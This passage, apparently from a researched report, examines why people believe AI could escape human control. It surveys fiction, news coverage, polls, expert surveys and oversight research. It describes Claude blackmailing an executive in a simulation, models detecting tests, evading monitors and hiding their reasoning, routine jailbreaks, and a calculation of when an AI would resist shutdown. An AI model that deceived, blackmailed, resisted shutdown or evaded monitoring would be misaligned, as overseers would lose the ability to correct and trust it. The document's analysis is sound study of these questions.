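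Even if the gap is real, it is small. If finding films realistic caused all of it, and everyone who finds them realistic stopped doing so, the share of these 630 people who think AI could take over the world would fall from 22.4% to 18.9%. On this rough estimate, about a sixth of the belief comes from taking films at face value. The estimate can't include anything that both groups absorbed from the same culture.

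People who found the films realistic were less gloomy about AI than those who did not. They were less likely to think that AI could replace jobs (54% against 69%) or run surveillance (45% against 59%). Among respondents who were either optimistic or pessimistic about the future of AI, 83% of those who found the films realistic were optimistic, compared with 64% of those who found them unrealistic. Perhaps respondents had different films in mind. More than half called the portrayal of AI in *Her*, a love story, realistic, but only 35% said the same about the *Terminator* films.

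Differences between men and women also don't fit well with the idea that more exposure to the story simply makes people more afraid. In the British survey, 48% of men and 39% of women had heard the idea that computers might become more powerful than people. In the American survey, women were generally more anxious about AI. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so they give only a hint that the people who knew the story best may not have been the most afraid.

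### The "killer robots" experiment

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and found more opposition to autonomous weapons among science fiction fans. They summarise the results on the website Good Authority. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to scare the public.

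Young and Carpenter tested this by varying whether the survey used the term "killer robots". They also varied the order of the questions, so that half the sample said which popular films and series they had seen and then answered questions about the weapons, while the other half did the reverse. If fiction influences people's opinions, being reminded of it just before answering should make them more hostile to the weapons.

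Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had also found in an earlier survey that the "killer robots" label made no difference to opinion. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people were. Asking about films first strengthened their opposition, but only among the most devoted fans.

The first part of that result is a correlation, and fans differ from other people in many ways. The second part is more interesting, because fans didn't choose the order of the questions. It suggests that thinking about the films affected their answers a few minutes later. However, looking at subgroups after finding nothing in the full sample makes a chance result more likely, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

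The null results have limits too. Asking people whether they have seen *The Terminator* exposes them to very little fiction, and it can't undo or repeat the effect of having grown up with it. Opposing autonomous weapons is also different from expecting to lose control of them. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill may object most strongly to one that follows its orders perfectly. When Young and Carpenter let people explain their views, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons.

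### Easy to imagine, hard to believe

More recent research suggests a different role for fiction. For *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 university students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what they expected to happen.

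The students found bad futures much easier to describe than good ones, and often used film titles to do so. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were vaguer and mostly involved better healthcare or robots that do the dishes. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without being asked about it. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, though seven of those eight had mentioned it.

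However, most of the students didn't expect the films to come true. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. The students typically thought that it exaggerates a real problem and that anything like the worst scenarios was 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films so one-sided.

This could explain why polls find widespread worry about AI that people don't seem to hold firmly. A vivid scenario makes it easy for people to tell a pollster they are "somewhat concerned" or think it "somewhat likely", even if they would bet against it. Vicsek and Pinter didn't test this explanation, and their small sample of students can't represent the Hungarian public, let alone Americans. They conducted interviews rather than an experiment, so they can show how people use science fiction when they talk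 about AI, but not what they would have believed without it.

Only 15 of the students liked science fiction, yet the others knew the plots from jokes, memes and conversations. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it", one said. If such indirect exposure is common, comparing viewers with non-viewers will underestimate the influence of fiction, because the non-viewers have picked up much of the same material.

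Films also seem to be losing some of their influence as people use AI themselves. In the second round of interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or similar tools, and they relied less on science fiction when describing what they expected. Some thought using AI had shown that the films were exaggerated, while others thought such fluent chatbots made the films more plausible. Concern about AI ending the human race was about as common among Americans in June 2025 as in late 2023, so familiarity with chatbots has not made the worry disappear.

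### Did the stories or the fear come first?

Science fiction may shape attitudes to AI, but those attitudes may also shape which fiction people choose. People who are already afraid of machines may choose frightening films, which would make fiction seem more influential than it is. That could account for the devoted fans in Young and Carpenter's survey. But people who love technology also watch a lot of science fiction, and this would hide any fear the films cause. An enthusiast might come out of *The Terminator* more worried than before and still be calmer about robots than someone who avoids the genre. The positive correlations found by Sundar and colleagues, among others, are therefore compatible with films making each viewer slightly more afraid.

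Both the stories and the public's fear may also come from an older intuition. Golem legends and *Frankenstein* long predate computers, but their audiences were familiar with rebellious servants and disobedient children. Čapek's robots are recognisably exploited workers. If people judge clever machines by what they know of clever people, writers and audiences could reach the same idea independently, and films would be popular partly because they dramatise something viewers already find plausible. In that case the belief would have survived without Hollywood, though people would probably picture the machines differently.

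Comparing countries with different robot fiction could help test whether stories shape this belief. Some of Japan's best-loved fictional robots side with humans, such as Astro Boy, a powerful robot child who protects people, and Doraemon, a robot cat who helps a schoolboy. Cave and colleagues mention earlier evidence that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive than the British about AI as a friend. This fits the idea that stories shape attitudes, but a culture comfortable with robots would also produce friendlier stories about them. Wanting a robot as a friend is also different from expecting to be able to overrule it. Vicsek and Pinter add that Western science fiction has influenced audiences worldwide, so people who grew up with Astro Boy may well know the Terminator too.

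## What do the news and AI companies say about control, and does it change minds?

For decades, newspapers have covered the idea that AI could escape human control. Since 2023, researchers and the heads of AI companies have also repeatedly warned about it in public. People who read several pages of such warnings immediately become more negative about AI, and probably somewhat more worried about control. But Americans' overall view of AI barely changed between March and September 2026, despite several prominent warnings in that period.

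### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examines how *The New York Times* wrote about AI from January 1986 to mid-2016. Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million articles for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and found over 8,000. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic and ticked any specific hopes or concerns it expressed. One concern was loss of control, with Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples.

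The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s. AI also became a much more common subject after 2009, so the number of these articles rose even faster than their share. Overall, there were still roughly two to three times as many optimistic articles about AI as pessimistic ones.

The increase started from a very low base. The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in 30 years, or fewer than eight a year. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if just one of the three workers ticked it, because requiring two would have missed too many real cases. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the ticked paragraphs did not express it. If the error rate was similar for loss of control, around 45 of the 231 mentions were counted wrongly. Fast and Horvitz did find a similar rise in Reddit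 posts from 2010 to 2015, using a program they had trained on the newspaper paragraphs.

Fast and Horvitz defined the concern as humans losing control of *powerful* AI systems, so their count can't separate fear of a machine's intelligence from fear of its independence. Their examples suggest where some of the increase came from. One is a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to "loss of human control", a debate that Horvitz had helped organise. Another, from 2015, describes the worries of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. At least some of the growing worry in the newspaper therefore came from reports of what experts and famous people had said, so it is hard to treat news coverage and expert warnings as separate influences on the public.

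There is less evidence about recent coverage. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a study by Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), who found that news outlets convey "AI anxiety" by depicting AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of human control. This depiction doesn't require AI to be especially intelligent. Other articles mention capability, though often only in passing. Fortune's *64% of Americans say AI is developing too fast, AP-NORC poll finds* (2026), an Associated Press report from October, refers to the risk that "powerful AI models" could evade human control. The article doesn't argue that a weaker model would be easier to control, though a reader could easily infer this from the word "powerful".

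### What people say in their own words

News articles are evidence of what people could have read, which may differ from what they think. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like..." and explain their answer. They recruited almost 13,000 people on Prolific, about 1,000 in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. After removing some answers, including those that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, they had 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group metaphors with similar meanings, then merged the groups into 20 main metaphors.

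The most common metaphors were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant and a robot (8% each). Only one of the 20 categories, "lifeform", mentions escaping human control in its description. It covers things like plants and ecosystems that can spread by themselves, "potentially beyond human control". It made up 2% of the metaphors, and its share didn't clearly grow over time. Its published examples are gentle, such as a tree of knowledge that keeps growing. A few metaphors in other categories hint at danger, including a mention of the Terminator among the robots and a "tame wolf" among the animals.

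This is a useful check on the polls because people weren't given a statement to agree with, so agreement bias couldn't inflate the numbers. But it probably understates worry about control, because Cheng and colleagues asked for the best metaphor for how AI *works*, which invites people to describe what it does rather than what might go wrong. Someone who compares AI to a search engine today may still expect to lose control of a later version.

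The metaphors also became more human-like over the period. Cheng and colleagues measured this by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence about AI better than "it". Human-likeness rose by 34% on this measure, and warmth rose by 41% on a separate one. People whose metaphors were more human-like and warmer generally trusted AI more.

In YouGov's polls, concern about AI ending the human race fell between April 2023 and the end of 2024, even though people had come to think of AI as more human. That change could have made them more afraid if people fear clever machines because they compare them to clever people. But they may have had helpful people in mind, since comparisons with friends, teachers and assistants all became more common.

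The fear is much easier to find where people gather to discuss it. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) draws on 2,428 posts from two Reddit groups, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. Language models helped sort the posts into 14 themes and then into five broader categories. "Autonomy and sense of control" made up 14% of the posts. Most of these were about existential risk and AI systems with the wrong goals, and a few were about privacy. The published counts total only 1,185 posts, so the percentages appear to cover less than half of them.

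A much larger group, 39%, was about how hard people found it to control their own use of chatbots. For many of these users, "losing control" meant being unable to stop chatting, which has nothing to do with whether anyone can switch the chatbot off.

Emotion-labeling software detected relatively high levels of fear in posts about autonomy and control. Some users came close to saying that smarter machines are harder to control. After following expert discussions of AI risk, one user was "genuinely terrified" by the idea of systems "infinitely times better than humans". Others compared humans to livestock and doubted that systems "far smarter than us" would keep serving human interests.

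These groups attract people who are already worried, so the percentages can't be applied to the general public. But the posts show that some people reason that greater intelligence leads to a loss of control, and that at least one of them was reacting to what experts had said.

### What researchers and companies have warned about

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter asks whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk "loss of control of our civilization". It connects intelligence and control more directly than most later statements.

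The best-known of these is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence doesn't mention control or intelligence, so someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could sign it as readily as someone who fears a disobedient machine.

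On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement implies that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system, but it does not address whether every smaller improvement makes control harder.

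In 2026, the warnings came from inside the companies and were more about speed. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. According to Fortune, company leaders wanted to give government regulation time to catch up, while President Trump opposed slowing down because China might gain an advantage.

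Amodei gave more detail in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In one proposal, which links capability to control fairly directly, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

A slowdown is only useful if the extra time is used to improve safeguards. The case for one therefore depends on a particular version of the slope claim, in which control gets harder because AI is improving faster than the safeguards are. Someone who thinks a smart enough AI would be uncontrollable whatever engineers did would have more reason to want a ban. A headline about AI leaders fearing a loss of control could reflect either view, and people who read only the headline won't know which.

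### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics have long suspected that these warnings benefit the companies whose leaders make them. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which could attract investors. Strict rules could also help large companies, because they can afford the lawyers and safety tests that would bankrupt a smaller competitor. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would shape the rules to suit itself.

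*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses a related charge, that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment and makes technology executives more prominent, and that this distracts from the harm AI already does.

The paper disputes each link in this argument. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and fast development may then have caused the worries about existential risk rather than resulted from them. More investment also wouldn't necessarily distract from present harms, because those harms can damage companies' brands, which gives companies their own reasons to discuss them. However, the paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could be a distraction.

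The public's belief probably didn't come from marketing. Many Americans already worried in 2015, years before ChatGPT, that AI threatened human existence, and worry about losing control of AI had been growing in *The New York Times* for some time before that. Companies may have spread the idea since then. But many of the people who give these warnings have no AI product to sell. Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 and then spoke publicly about the dangers.

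The point about regulation is harder to dismiss. A slowdown that applied to everyone would delay the leading companies' new products, but it might also protect their lead. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each of these effects matters to an executive, and a self-interested warning can still be correct. The public may not find it convincing, though, since most Americans don't trust the leaders of AI companies.

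### An experiment with five reading packets

Hou and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment on whether these texts persuade. Between January and May 2026, they recruited 900 Americans on Prolific, who answered questions about AI, read a seven- or eight-page packet of three articles, and then answered more questions. Participants took a short test on each article, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine answers right, leaving 815 people.

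Four of the packets explained AI neutrally. Two covered large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two covered recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films on Netflix. For each subject, one packet used anthropomorphic language and the other avoided it. For example, the anthropomorphic version says that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other refers only to "the mechanisms behind them".

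The fifth packet, which the researchers call "Doomsday", was about the dangers of AI. It contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Hinton's warnings, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which AI models turned against their employers. In one simulation, Anthropic's model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The packet is a good sample of the expert and company warnings that people might come across.

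Anthropomorphic language made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, and their Bayes factors, calculated from the combined results, supported no effect of wording for 12 of them. The result for the other, how well AI will teach children, was inconclusive. For views about loss of control, the data were about seven times more likely if the wording had no effect than if it had one. The result for those views was inconclusive when only the language-model packets were counted, so a small effect is still possible there. The researchers acknowledge that a lifetime of reading that AI "thinks" and "decides" could have more influence than one afternoon's reading.

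After reading the packet about the dangers of AI, people rated AI's impact on society less positively, by an average of 0.40 points on a five-point scale (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change), while average ratings in the other four groups rose slightly. They also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, by 0.32 points (Bayes factor of 37). The packet didn't noticeably change how much responsibility they assigned to users or developers when AI causes harm, or their overall views about AI replacing human workers.

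Hou and colleagues also report strong evidence that the packet led people to use more anthropomorphic language in their own descriptions of a chatbot conversation. But the Bayes factor was only 2.7, which is inconclusive by the thresholds they use elsewhere in the paper.

### Did the warnings change views about control?

For loss of control, the Bayes factor was 0.68, which is inconclusive. But it comes from comparing answers before and after reading, and the two sets of questions were different.

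Before reading, participants rated how much they agreed that AI can influence people's opinions and decisions, that people may rely on it too much for important decisions, and that it may become harder to override as it becomes more advanced. After reading, they rated three different statements: that AI may increasingly act in ways nobody fully understands, that future AI may do harm that people can't control, and that people may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI.

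The first set is easier to agree with. Almost anyone who has used social media could accept that AI influences opinions, whereas being unable to turn a machine off is a much stronger claim. Average agreement fell in all five groups:

| Packet | People | Before reading | After reading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, anthropomorphic | 175 | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, not anthropomorphic | 162 | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
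| Recommendation systems, anthropomorphic | 191 | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, not anthropomorphic | 190 | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
| Dangers of AI | 97 | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

Reading about blackmail and extinction probably made people more worried about losing control, even though the last row shows a slight fall in worry. All the groups had the same change of questions, so it is fairer to compare them with one another. The fall was 0.21 points smaller among people who read about the dangers of AI than among those who read about language models, and 0.58 points smaller than among those who read about recommendation systems. The published *p*-values imply a margin of error of roughly 0.18 points for each comparison, so the effect relative to the language-model packets could be very small.

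Only 3 of the 100 people who read about the dangers of AI failed the reading test, compared with 63 of the 400 who read about language models. The people who remained may therefore have differed in more than what they had read, which weakens these comparisons.

People who read the neutral packet about language models ended up about 0.4 points more worried about control than people who read the one about recommendation systems, a surprisingly large difference given that neither text was meant to be alarming. This could be a sign that readers believe the slope claim, because a language model seems far more intelligent than a system that suggests films. One of the language-model articles compares a model's performance to that of PhD students.

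A simpler explanation, however, is that agreement with just one of the three statements people rated afterwards could have produced much of the gap. That statement was that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands, and another article in the same packets is about how nobody fully understands language models.

Hou and colleagues asked their slope question, about overriding more advanced AI, only before the reading, so their study can't show whether any of the packets would have changed people's answers to it. Testing that would need a new experiment that asks the question both before and after the reading, or asks it only afterwards and compares the groups. Their paper also doesn't show how many people agreed, because it gives only the question's average with the two easier statements, but the researchers have published the anonymised answers, so anyone could calculate the number.

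### From the experiment to the whole country

Even warnings as short as a headline seem to have an effect. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, who saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about present harms. Participants were still much more worried about present harms.

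This is good evidence against the idea that warnings about extinction distract ordinary people from everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the evidence doesn't show whether the warnings distract governments and funders, who have limited budgets and may have to choose.

Both experiments measured opinions immediately after people read something the researchers had chosen. Outside an experiment, people can skip or forget an article, and they also see stories about new medicines and clever chatbots. National polls taken before and after a burst of warnings give a rough idea of how much effect such warnings have in everyday life.

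The Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans in March and September 2026 whether AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives. In March, 55% expected more harm, and 53% did in September, after the recent warnings about rogue AI agents. The share who expected more good was 34% both times. The March poll had 1,397 respondents and a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the margin of error for the difference between them is around 4.7 points. The warnings could therefore have raised the true share expecting more harm by two or three points without the polls showing it, but are unlikely to have raised it by ten.

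Opinion had changed much more before then. Quinnipiac University Poll found that the share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a similar trend in polling by Bentley University and Gallup, in which nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. The warnings of September 2026 can't have caused either increase, and growing worry about jobs may have had more to do with them.

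The Quinnipiac question isn't ideal for this purpose, because someone could become convinced that AI will escape human control in 20 years and still think it will mostly be helpful in their daily life until then. Other polls may also have caught a change that this one missed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The quickly rising concerns in its title are about AI in general rather than control in particular.

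The best evidence would come from asking the same people about control before and after the warnings, but the Annenberg panel had finished both of its 2026 rounds by July.

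## Do AI researchers share the belief, and do measurements support it?

AI researchers are less likely than the public to expect AI to escape human control, but they disagree widely with each other. The best argument that smarter machines are harder to control doesn't assume that machines want power, so the most common objection doesn't apply to it. Measurements up to December 2026 are mixed. Newer models follow instructions better, but people are finding it harder to check what the models do.

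### Where experts and the public answered the same questions

The largest comparison is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center report. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults from a probability-based panel in August 2024, and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts had written papers for or spoken at one of 21 AI conferences.

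Both groups judged how likely AI is to "think on its own" within 20 years. Among the public, 40% said this was extremely or very likely and 22% said it was unlikely. Among the experts, 25% said it was extremely or very likely and 48% said it was unlikely. Excluding people who were unsure or didn't answer, 74% of the public and 49% of the experts thought it at least somewhat likely.

The gap was similar on whether AI will cause major harm to humans, which 35% of the public and 20% of the experts called extremely or very likely. Neither question mentions control. "Think on its own" is also ambiguous, because an expert might expect machines to act with very little supervision but still deny that they think. Only about 13% of the experts who were emailed took part, so the results may not represent the field.

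Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) did ask about control in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 statements, chosen at random from 71, about what AI will do within ten years. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 ("will not happen") to +100 ("will happen").

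| In ten years, AI... | Public | Experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| is ahead of humans in its abilities | +29.5 | +25.0 | 4.5 |
| is more intelligent than humans | +17.6 | −5.9 | 23.5 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18.1 | −24.2 | 42.3 |
| considers humans as a threat | −11.6 | −46.7 | 35.1 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 | 56.2 |

The two groups had almost the same expectations about AI's abilities. On average, both expected it to get ahead of humans, but the experts expected it to stay controllable, while the public expected it to escape control without destroying humanity.

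Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so the margin of error for a gap between the groups is roughly 28 points. The 42-point gap on control is well outside that margin, but the gap on intelligence is not. The public's ratings also clustered closer to the middle of the scale, which makes the gaps look bigger for statements that experts thought very unlikely.

The public rated the personal risk from AI that is more intelligent than humans at +49.0, almost as high as the risk from AI that humans can't control (+57.2). Experts rated the first at only +15.7 and the second at +43.9. This could mean that the public assumes a very intelligent AI would be hard to control, whereas experts treat intelligence and controllability as separate. But people were rating the risk to themselves, which could include losing their job to a very intelligent AI that obeys its owner.

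Across all 71 statements, the average risk rating was +34.7 for the public and +19.3 for the experts. Experts may worry less because they know more about how AI works, or because people who think well of AI are more likely to work in the field. Neither survey can distinguish between these explanations.

### A tool or an agent

Experts disagree widely, which averages don't show. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects estimates of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, nicknamed *p(doom)*. They range from 0% for Yann LeCun to about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and almost 100% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. LeCun and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the same line of research, so a lack of technical knowledge can't explain their disagreement.

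*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, whose answers tended to fall into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species than a piece of software.

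Three of the survey's statements bear directly on control. The last three columns give average agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
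| "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs" | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The third statement, that a threat to control will appear once AI is advanced enough, is unusually close to the slope claim. About half of the experts agreed with it, and the three professional groups gave fairly similar answers. The groups differed much more about the off switch. Many academics and engineers seem to accept that advanced AI might try to preserve itself but are less sure that it would succeed.

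Field found that the least worried experts were also the least familiar with research on AI safety, and suggests that explaining the basic concepts would help. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Learning about such ideas might make people worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to read about them. The sample is also weak, because only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and no more than about ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme.

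These surveys are getting old for such a fast-moving field. More recently, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report published in May 2026. According to the report, existing oversight methods largely work well for today's systems but depend on features of those systems that are likely to disappear. The experts disagreed about how serious this would be. Some of the disagreement was over whether watching what an AI does, and blocking harmful actions, would be enough if nobody could follow its reasoning. AISI chose whom to interview, so these views can't be compared with the percentages from Pew.

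### Why intelligence might make control harder

Researchers have made this argument since the field began. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. In a radio talk the same year, he considered "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a remedy, but said that even if it worked, people would feel greatly humbled.

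The statistician I. J. Good, who broke codes with Turing during the war, added a reason to expect the change to be fast. In 1965 he defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He meant that people would depend on the machine's own help to control it, and he didn't argue that it would be disobedient.

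Neither argument explains why a machine would resist being stopped. The usual explanation now is instrumental convergence. An AI that has been switched off can't finish its task, so almost any task gives it a reason to stay on.

A simple calculation shows where intelligence comes in. Suppose an AI's operators are about to switch it off, and it chooses whatever gives it the best chance of finishing its task. Let *p* be the probability that it finishes if it keeps running, *q* the probability that an attempt to stay on would work, and *c* the cost of the attempt, measured as a lost chance of finishing. Resisting is worthwhile if:

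*q* × *p* > *c*

If *p* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.05, resisting is worthwhile once *q* is above about 0.06. An AI with a 1% chance of success should therefore accept being switched off, while one with a 50% chance should resist, even if both have the same goal. A more capable system has a higher *q*, so it can act on a reason to resist that the weaker system also has but cannot act on. This is the strongest form of the slope claim, and it implies that good behaviour in weak systems is poor evidence of how strong ones will behave.

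Designers can make the AI value being stopped. If accepting shutdown is worth *s* to it, resisting is worthwhile only if *q* × (*p* − *s*) > *c*, which can't happen when *s* is at least as large as *p*. But if *s* is larger than *p*, the AI has a reason to get itself switched off instead of doing its job. Nate Soares and colleagues discussed this difficulty in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found no fully satisfactory solution.

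The calculation assumes that an AI consistently chooses whatever best achieves a goal. Alex Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a broad class of simplified environments, the best strategy for most goals involves avoiding shutdown. However, their proof doesn't show that the systems companies train will follow such strategies.

Hinton argues from examples rather than from a theory of goals. He says the only case he can think of in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. Whether there are others depends on what counts as control, since brilliant people often work for less brilliant bosses. Such cases are limited evidence about superintelligence, because the differences in intelligence are small and laws and institutions support the bosses. The mother and baby may be a more useful example. Evolution gave mothers a strong concern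 for their babies, which suggests that a much more intelligent party can be controllable if it has the right motives. Hinton has proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI.

### Does a machine have to want power?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks this argument confuses intelligence with ambition. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, which he argues is different from wanting something. He says the two go together in humans because we evolved by competing with one another, but AI needn't inherit our desire to dominate because engineers design it.

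LeCun made a similar case with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that animals evolved a survival instinct because those without one died out, and that AI has no such history. LeCun also often says that the people who most want to be in charge are seldom the most intelligent.

Pinker and LeCun's argument is a good reply to anyone who expects a smart AI to rebel because a smart, ambitious employee might, but it doesn't address the calculation above. There, the AI has no wish to dominate anyone and no survival instinct, and it stays on only because it can't finish the task otherwise. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point to LeCun in a 2019 online debate, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Russell's side agrees with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate, but sees this as a reason to worry,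 since a more intelligent AI won't automatically have better goals.

LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would build such a robot without safeguards, and that designers could add more if they noticed unexpected behaviour. This engineering approach should work if problems show up early, while people can still correct the systems. It is less reassuring if dangerous behaviour appears only in systems capable enough to get away with it, as the calculation predicts. Pinker and LeCun could still be right that careful testing will be enough, but distinguishing intelligence from ambition doesn't establish that.

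### Better at following instructions, harder to oversee

Recent measurements suggest that AI is getting better at carrying out instructions but worse at showing its state to a controller. These are the two halves of the ISO and IEC definition of controllability.

Most of the evidence of improvement comes from the companies' own reports. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The small model was less capable in many ways but better at doing what people asked, so training mattered more than size. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that 2.1% of GPT-5's responses in realistic conversations were deceptive, compared with 4.8% for its earlier model o3. That November, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.5 as the most robustly aligned model it had released, which roughly means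 the most reliable at behaving as intended.

If intelligence alone determined how controllable a model is, these newer, more capable models should have done worse. But the companies choose the tests and have a commercial interest in the results. More seriously, AISI reported in May that frontier models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, so a better score could reflect either better behaviour or a better ability to spot tests.

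Safeguards against misuse have also improved. The time that testers at the AI Security Institute needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government press release. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. The increase shows that developers can strengthen safeguards as their models become more capable. It doesn't show that the models are easier to correct or switch off, because these safeguards make a model refuse some of its users' instructions.

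The evidence on the other side is about monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers often use a second AI model to review an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models to track the properties that make this monitoring possible. They found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

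AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models can solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. They also have more control over what their written reasoning shows. In simulations where researchers told models to get past restrictions, recent models avoided detection more often when the monitor saw only their actions.

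These results are the most direct support for the slope claim so far, and they come from a government body that doesn't sell AI. However, the models in the simulations were following instructions, so the tests measured ability, and a model that is able to do something may never try it unprompted. AISI also mentions recent incidents, including one during its own testing, in which AI systems failed to behave as intended. These incidents show that the problem isn't purely theoretical, but they don't show whether smarter models misbehave more often, because companies also give smarter models more work and more access.

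### Do smarter models make more coherent mistakes?

How an AI fails also matters for control, since it could pursue the wrong goal or just behave erratically. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which of these happens. One co-author, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, also ran a small survey in which people ranked smarter entities as less coherent.

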